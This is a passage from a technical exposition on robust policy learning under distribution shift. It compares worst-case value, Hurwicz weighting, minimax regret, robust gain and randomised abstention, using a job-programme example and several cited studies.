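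The joint Wasserstein ball is most useful as a stress test of where the policy draws its boundary. Adjaho and Christensen suggest plotting each policy's robust value against the radius. Any fall steeper than one unit per unit of radius comes from people whose covariates shift across the boundary.

A policy that does badly under matched ranks, the most favourable pairing of potential outcomes, fails this test whatever the true pairing is. Because the true pairing is unknown, a policy that does well under matched ranks must also do well under reversed ranks to pass.

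### Two correct guarantees for one policy

Suppose again that everyone in the source earns exactly their group's mean under the policy that admits the long-term unemployed. A joint KL ball of radius 0.223 guarantees 15.5, and a Wasserstein outcome budget of 2 guarantees 16.2. Both figures are correct because each is the minimum over a different set of populations. The KL ball allows a larger share of long-term unemployed people but no new earnings levels, whereas the Wasserstein set allows new earnings levels but keeps the mix of people fixed.

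If the target lies in both sets, the higher of the two guarantees holds, and often an even higher value can be guaranteed. Here the Wasserstein set keeps the mix fixed and the KL ball excludes earnings that didn't occur in a group, so both sets together allow no shift and the guarantee is the full 18.2. If the analyst is sure only that the target lies in at least one of the sets, the guarantee is 15.5.

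A low robust value therefore indicates a bad policy only if the competing policies were evaluated on the same quantity, with the same uncertainty set and radius. Mandal, for example, maximises a worst-case advantage over the opposite treatment for everyone, which isn't on the same scale as a worst-case average outcome. The analyst should report the source value alongside the robust value, because the robust value alone doesn't show how much of it reflects the policy and how much the radius.

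### Robustness as insurance

Blanchet and colleagues treat the fall in the best robust value as the premium for insurance against a shift. They note that the actual loss is smaller than this premium if no shift occurs.

The difference between the two can be large. In the table above, the best source value is 17.6, from admitting no one, and the best robust value is 2.6 lower, at 15.0, from admitting everyone. But if nothing shifts, admitting everyone still yields 17.4, so the government loses only 0.2 by choosing the robust policy. It loses the other 2.4 only if the harmful shift occurs. In return, its worst case rises from 14.0 to 15.0.

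The premium is almost zero in the Michigan voting study. Blanchet and colleagues find that the ordinary value of the learned trees hardly changes as the training radius goes from 0 to 0.4. The trees' robust value at a fixed radius of 0.2 rises until the training radius reaches about 0.2, then levels off. The fall in the guarantee is a poor measure of the premium, as a Wasserstein budget for outcomes shows. At a radius of 4 the guarantee falls by 4, but the robust policy is the source-optimal one, so the premium is zero and the government gets no extra protection.

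The insurance analogy is limited because a premium is fixed in advance, whereas the loss from using a robust policy depends on what happens. If the adopting state turns out to have no long-term unemployed people, admitting everyone yields 1.0 less than admitting no one, five times the loss in the source. The theory also does not guarantee that the robust policy will do much better than the source-optimal one after a harmful shift beyond the radius, as Blanchet and colleagues suggest it would. If the mix becomes 50/50 and the warehouse jobs are missing too, admitting everyone yields 13.0 and admitting no one yields 14.0, so the policy chosen for robustness to a change in the mix does worse.

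### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A max-min rule depends on a single population in the set, however implausible, and ignores how policies compare in the others. *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (2023) calls the rule overly pessimistic, following a criticism the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1951.

One reply is that the uncertainty set is often at fault. Wang and colleagues say that guarding against populations that can't occur when only responses change is a "waste" of the budget. Separate budgets for covariate and concept shift exclude those populations, which is the best remedy when the analyst knows that one of the shifts is small or absent. However, the objection also applies to populations that are possible but unlikely.

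Kido suggests a different remedy, a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. If w is the weight on the worst case, then in the table admitting everyone scores 19 − 4w and admitting no one scores 20 − 6w, so admitting everyone scores higher when w is above 1/2. The score is no longer a guarantee. At w = 3/4, admitting everyone scores 16.0, but that policy could still yield only 15.0 in the target.

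For a small joint KL ball, the Hurwicz rule turns out to add little. The best case lies about as far above the mean as the worst case lies below it, so the mixture is approximately

$$\mathbb E_P[Y]-(2w-1)\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_P(Y)}.$$

When the weight w on the worst case is above one half, the rule is equivalent to the ordinary worst case at a radius of (2w − 1)²δ. A weight of three quarters, for example, has the same effect as dividing the radius by four, so an analyst who finds the worst case too harsh could have chosen a smaller ball instead. When w is below one half, the rule rewards variance.

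### Minimax regret

Minimax regret changes the comparison instead. For each population in the set, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best allowed policy for that population, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U(\delta)}\Big\{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}V(\pi';Q)-V(\pi;Q)\Big\}.$$

The robust regret in earlier sections is a different quantity because it compares two policies' worst cases, even when those cases occur in different populations.

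In the table, admitting everyone has its largest regret, 1.0, when no one is long-term unemployed. Admitting no one has the same largest regret, reached when the long-term unemployed share is 50%, although the robust values of the two policies differ by 1.0. If the government may use a lottery, admitting a random half of applicants lowers the largest regret to 0.5. The lottery's robust value is 14.5, between those of the two fixed policies.

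*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) shows that the trade-off can be more favourable, using the example of a seller who must order stock before demand is known. Over the same Wasserstein ball, the regret-minimising order has much lower regret than the max-min order, while its worst-case profit is lower by a far smaller amount. This is ex-ante regret, which compares a decision with the best decision for each distribution. Ex-post regret is stricter and compares it with what the seller would have ordered knowing the demand itself. For policies, the ex-post benchmark would give every person the better of their two potential outcomes, which no rule based on recorded contexts can do.

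Blanchet and colleagues set minimax regret aside because it doesn't converge to zero as the trial grows. That is a good reason not to judge a learning algorithm by minimax regret, but only a weak objection to using it to choose a policy. The lottery's regret stays at 0.5 even with unlimited trial data because it reflects ignorance of the target, which more source records can't reduce.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the regret-minimising rule when the treatment effect in a context is known only to lie between two limits. The paper's uncertainty comes from hidden confounding, but the same arithmetic applies to a Wasserstein outcome budget in each context, which lets the effect move by δ in either direction. The rule treats everyone in the context if both limits are positive, treats no one if both are negative, and randomises if the signs differ. Long-term unemployed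 people gain 3 from the programme in the trial, so at δ = 4 their effect lies between −1 and 7. Admitting a share s of them gives a regret of s × 1 if the effect is −1 and (1 − s) × 7 if it is 7. The rule admits 7/8 of them, the share at which these two regrets are equal.

Without randomization, the minimax regret rule treats people in a context if the sum of the two limits is positive. With a symmetric budget, that sum is twice the source effect, so the rule treats exactly the people who benefit in the source. Minimax regret then gives the naive policy, as the robust value does in this set.

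### Value or gain over treating no one

A government deciding whether to start a programme may care less about average earnings (the value) than about how much the programme changes them (the gain). In the Wasserstein balls of Adjaho and Christensen, with unbounded outcomes, robust gain and robust value give the same ranking of all policies that treat at least one person. They differ only in where they rank the policy of treating no one, because its gain is always zero but its robust value falls as the radius grows.

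The Kenyan study contains such a disagreement. Under matched ranks, the source-optimal policy has a higher robust value than training no one at every radius up to 100 shillings, the largest in the analysis, but its robust gain is positive only up to about 70 shillings. At a radius of 100 shillings, a policymaker who maximises robust value would therefore prefer this policy to training no one, while one who maximises robust gain would prefer to train no one.

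Robust value and robust gain disagree because robust value evaluates each policy in its own worst population, whereas robust gain compares both policies in the same population. Robust gain suits a government that must answer for harm the programme causes, but it ignores the benefit lost by not acting. In the earlier example, where an average outcome budget of 2 leads the government to cancel the job programme, the gain per resident could be anything from −0.5 to 3.5, and robust gain gives no weight to the possible 3.5. Minimax regret accounts for both the harm and the lost benefit, and a government using it would keep the programme if it could not choose at random.

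When outcomes have both a lower and an upper limit, the two criteria can also disagree about policies that treat at least some people. If the outcome is finding a job, a policy that treats 5% of people can't lower the employment rate by more than five percentage points. Suppose this policy has a gain of 0.01 in the source, while treating everyone has a gain of 0.02. At a radius of 0.1, the robust gains are −0.05 and −0.08, so the smaller programme ranks higher. Treating no one has a robust gain of zero, so it ranks above both.

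### When randomising raises the guarantee

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let a policy decline to choose for some people. A doctor or an existing rule might then decide, but in their analysis of shift, abstaining means a coin toss. They give the example of data from an older version of a vaccine, whose effects are close to those of the current one but not the same. Let the two potential outcomes in each context share a Wasserstein budget of δ, and let the policy treat a share s of the people in that context. The worst-case mean is

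$$s\,\mu_1(x)+(1-s)\,\mu_0(x)-\delta\max\{s,\,1-s\}.$$

If everyone gets the same action, the worst-case mean is δ below the source mean, because the whole shift allowed can fall on the outcome that everyone gets. If half the people get each action, lowering one outcome by δ lowers the average by only δ/2. For the long-term unemployed at δ = 4, the worst-case mean is 7.0 if all are admitted, 4.0 if none are, and 7.5 if a coin toss decides. The worst-case mean is linear in the share admitted on either side of one half, so no other share does better than the best of these three. The coin toss gives the highest worst-case mean whenever the source effect is smaller than δ in absolute value.

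The table shows what each criterion recommends at δ = 4 when every context has its own budget.

| Criterion | Recently unemployed (effect −1) | Long-term unemployed (effect +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust value, no lotteries | Don't admit | Admit |
| Robust value, lotteries allowed | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| Robust gain over treating no one | Don't admit | Don't admit |
| Minimax regret, no lotteries | Don't admit | Admit |
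| Minimax regret, lotteries allowed | Admit 3 in 8 | Admit 7 in 8 |

In the 50/50 target, choosing each person's action by coin toss raises the guarantee from 11.5 to 12.5. If responses carry over, it lowers the policy's value by the same amount, from 15.5 to 14.5.

The formula also connects robustness to an existing learning method, because maximising the robust value is the same as maximising the source value with a bonus of δ/2 added to the coin-toss value of each abstention. Sawarni and colleagues use half of the data to find a set of nearly optimal policies, let each abstain where it disagrees with the best one, and use the other half to choose among the results. Their theorem implies that the learned policy's robust value is below that of the best policy without lotteries by at most order v log n/(δη²n), where v measures the complexity of the class and η is the smallest propensity.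 This bound shrinks faster than the usual 1/√n, but the benchmark is easier, because the best policy with lotteries may have a higher robust value.

The benefit of randomising depends on how the analyst builds the uncertainty set. Sawarni and colleagues describe one ball around the training distribution, but their proof limits the shift separately in each context. If the limit applied only to the average shift across contexts, the worst case could concentrate the whole shift in groups that get a fixed action, and randomising for the others would not raise the guaranteed value. The limit must also apply to the two outcomes combined. A recession that lowers earnings by 4 with or without the programme is a total shift of 8, so the set excludes it at δ = 4. If each outcome had its own limit of 4, every policy's guaranteed value would fall by 4 and randomising would have no advantage. Lower bounds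 on outcomes also weaken the result, because the formula assumes that outcomes can fall by the full amount.

A coin toss amounts to a randomised trial in the adopting state, so the government would learn how its own residents respond. The formula leaves out this practical benefit.
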